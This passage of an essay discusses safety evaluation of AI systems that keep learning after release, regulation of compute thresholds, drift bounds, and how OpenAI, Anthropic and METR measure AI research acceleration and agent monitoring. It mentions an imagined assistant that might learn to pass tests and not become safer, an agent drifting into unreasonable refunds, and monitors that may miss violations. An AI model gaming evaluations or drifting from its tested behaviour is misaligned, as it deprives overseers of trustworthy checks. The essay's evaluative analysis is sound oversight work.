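Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that regulation and one-time safety testing both assume that a system doesn't change after release. Its example is an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot gradually learns to refuse less, even without an attacker. After six months, the evaluators' report, version numbers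 and published descriptions of the model are all out of date. An auditor would need continuous access, but constant testing could backfire because CodeBot might learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, asks who would be liable if a model learned to discriminate by race after its developer had taken effective steps to prevent it. In the example, a software firm retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate by using it. The agent caused the change but probably understood it least, while the developer, who understands models best, no longer controls this one. Rules aimed at a developer's conduct instead of its models would have a similar weakness if the important changes happen after release.

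The EU's high-risk rules and the American device rules both provide for systems that keep learning, though only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand, so the claim that regulation assumes a finished model is too broad. The criticism is stronger against rules that use computing power to decide which models to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. Retraining an agent on one company's refunds would use a tiny fraction of that, however much it changed the agent's behavior there.

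Wilf-Townsend also acknowledges that continual learning of this kind may never arrive, or may be harmless. Oxford AIGI thinks it is still some way off for the leading models, and excludes agents that only store notes, because harmful notes are easier to remove. That exclusion understates the risk from notes, since the simulated customer service agent learned to give unreasonable refunds entirely through its memory.

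Oxford AIGI suggests several remedies, none of them fully developed. Regulators could require logs of what a system learned, or a separation between the parts of a model that learn and the parts that keep it safe. They could also set a drift bound, which limits how far a system can change from the tested version before it needs a new evaluation. For the payments agent, drift could be the number of answers on the local test set that have changed since approval. But a bound of ten changed answers would allow ten new mistakes about permissions, so the company would need a stricter bound for answers about permissions.

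Another suggestion is to look inside the model and check that the mechanisms behind its refusals survive each update. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a model that keeps changing. If it worked, outside evaluators who don't know what 4417 means could still confirm that an agent refuses to help with fraud. The check wouldn't show whether the agent posts refunds correctly.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own agents

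AI companies that use their own agents for research also build and sell those agents, design their tests, and have evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave figures for the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August 1 and October 18, agents completed unaided 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 percent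 of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) describes how the company graded such tasks. An AI system, which OpenAI called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each session had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and called its measurement efforts preliminary. It updated the method before November.

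Leaving out uncertain sessions can change the published success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can't label 30 sessions out of 100 and counts 32 of the other 70 as successes. The published rate would be 46 percent, but the true rate could be from 32 to 62 percent. A reader needs to know how many sessions OpenAI excluded, and how often the classifier's labels match the judgments of the researchers who asked for the work.

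The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. At OpenAI's figures, it would be 52 percent if researchers gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the work, the rate would rise to 68 percent even if no agent improved. OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise from 23 to 46 percent is probably partly a real improvement, since agents did better in both ranges of task length, but readers can't tell how much from the published figures.

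An outsider can check the arithmetic and consistency of OpenAI's claims, but not the grades, because the sessions are private. Gear Live (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI had set that goal, defined it, measured its own progress and declared success. The definition was also fairly modest, requiring the ability to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

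Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader then assigned a level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. "Led" is one level below full autonomy, which Claude did not reach on any of the tasks.

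Claude both gathered the evidence about its own work and graded it. That could bias the result in either direction, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the tasks. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, so a grader slightly more willing to call a collaboration "led" could change the headline figure a lot. An outsider with access could check this with little effort by having people regrade 300 of the tasks, which would give a margin of error of about five points on a figure of 26 percent.

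Anthropic's figures on supervision raise the same question about what a person has checked. In August an automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Planted violations would help an outsider tell which.

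Outsiders can also try to draw conclusions from published figures alone. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But Kwa also assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and only someone with access to the code could check that. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

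In November, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Outsiders can't rerun that test either, but they have less reason to distrust it because Epoch AI has no agent to sell. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that none of the models met the organization's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general capability index.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has done something close to the on-site arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

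METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3. One index gave 1.9 for Anthropic's own models but 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR's estimates remained very uncertain after eleven weeks of access, partly because much of the confidential evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. An on-site evaluator may be limited by what insiders themselves know.

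Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

The access still changed what the public knows. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. It wrote there that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private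 version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of only the public report would have had little basis for that objection.

Reviewing documents remotely is less demanding and can still expose a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR could object to its small sample, coarse questions and framing without working on site. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see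 what would be withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor figures such as the 26 percent. Their independence will depend partly on who pays them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's internal usage data, but its lead author is an OpenAI employee and two of the university researchers involved worked as paid contractors for the company. The analysis may be sound, but because of these ties it isn't an outside check.

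The payments company's partner bank could borrow METR's terms for a much smaller review. The bank would pay the evaluator and choose the tasks. The payments company could remove customers' names and security details from the evaluator's report, but not the number of failures. The evaluator could say which conclusions rested on removed material. If the bank repeats the review every year, it should change evaluators occasionally. Anyone who has spent long enough at the company to judge code 4417 has learned the rule from the finance team, and may have picked up the team's mistakes and loyalties too. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years for a similar reason.
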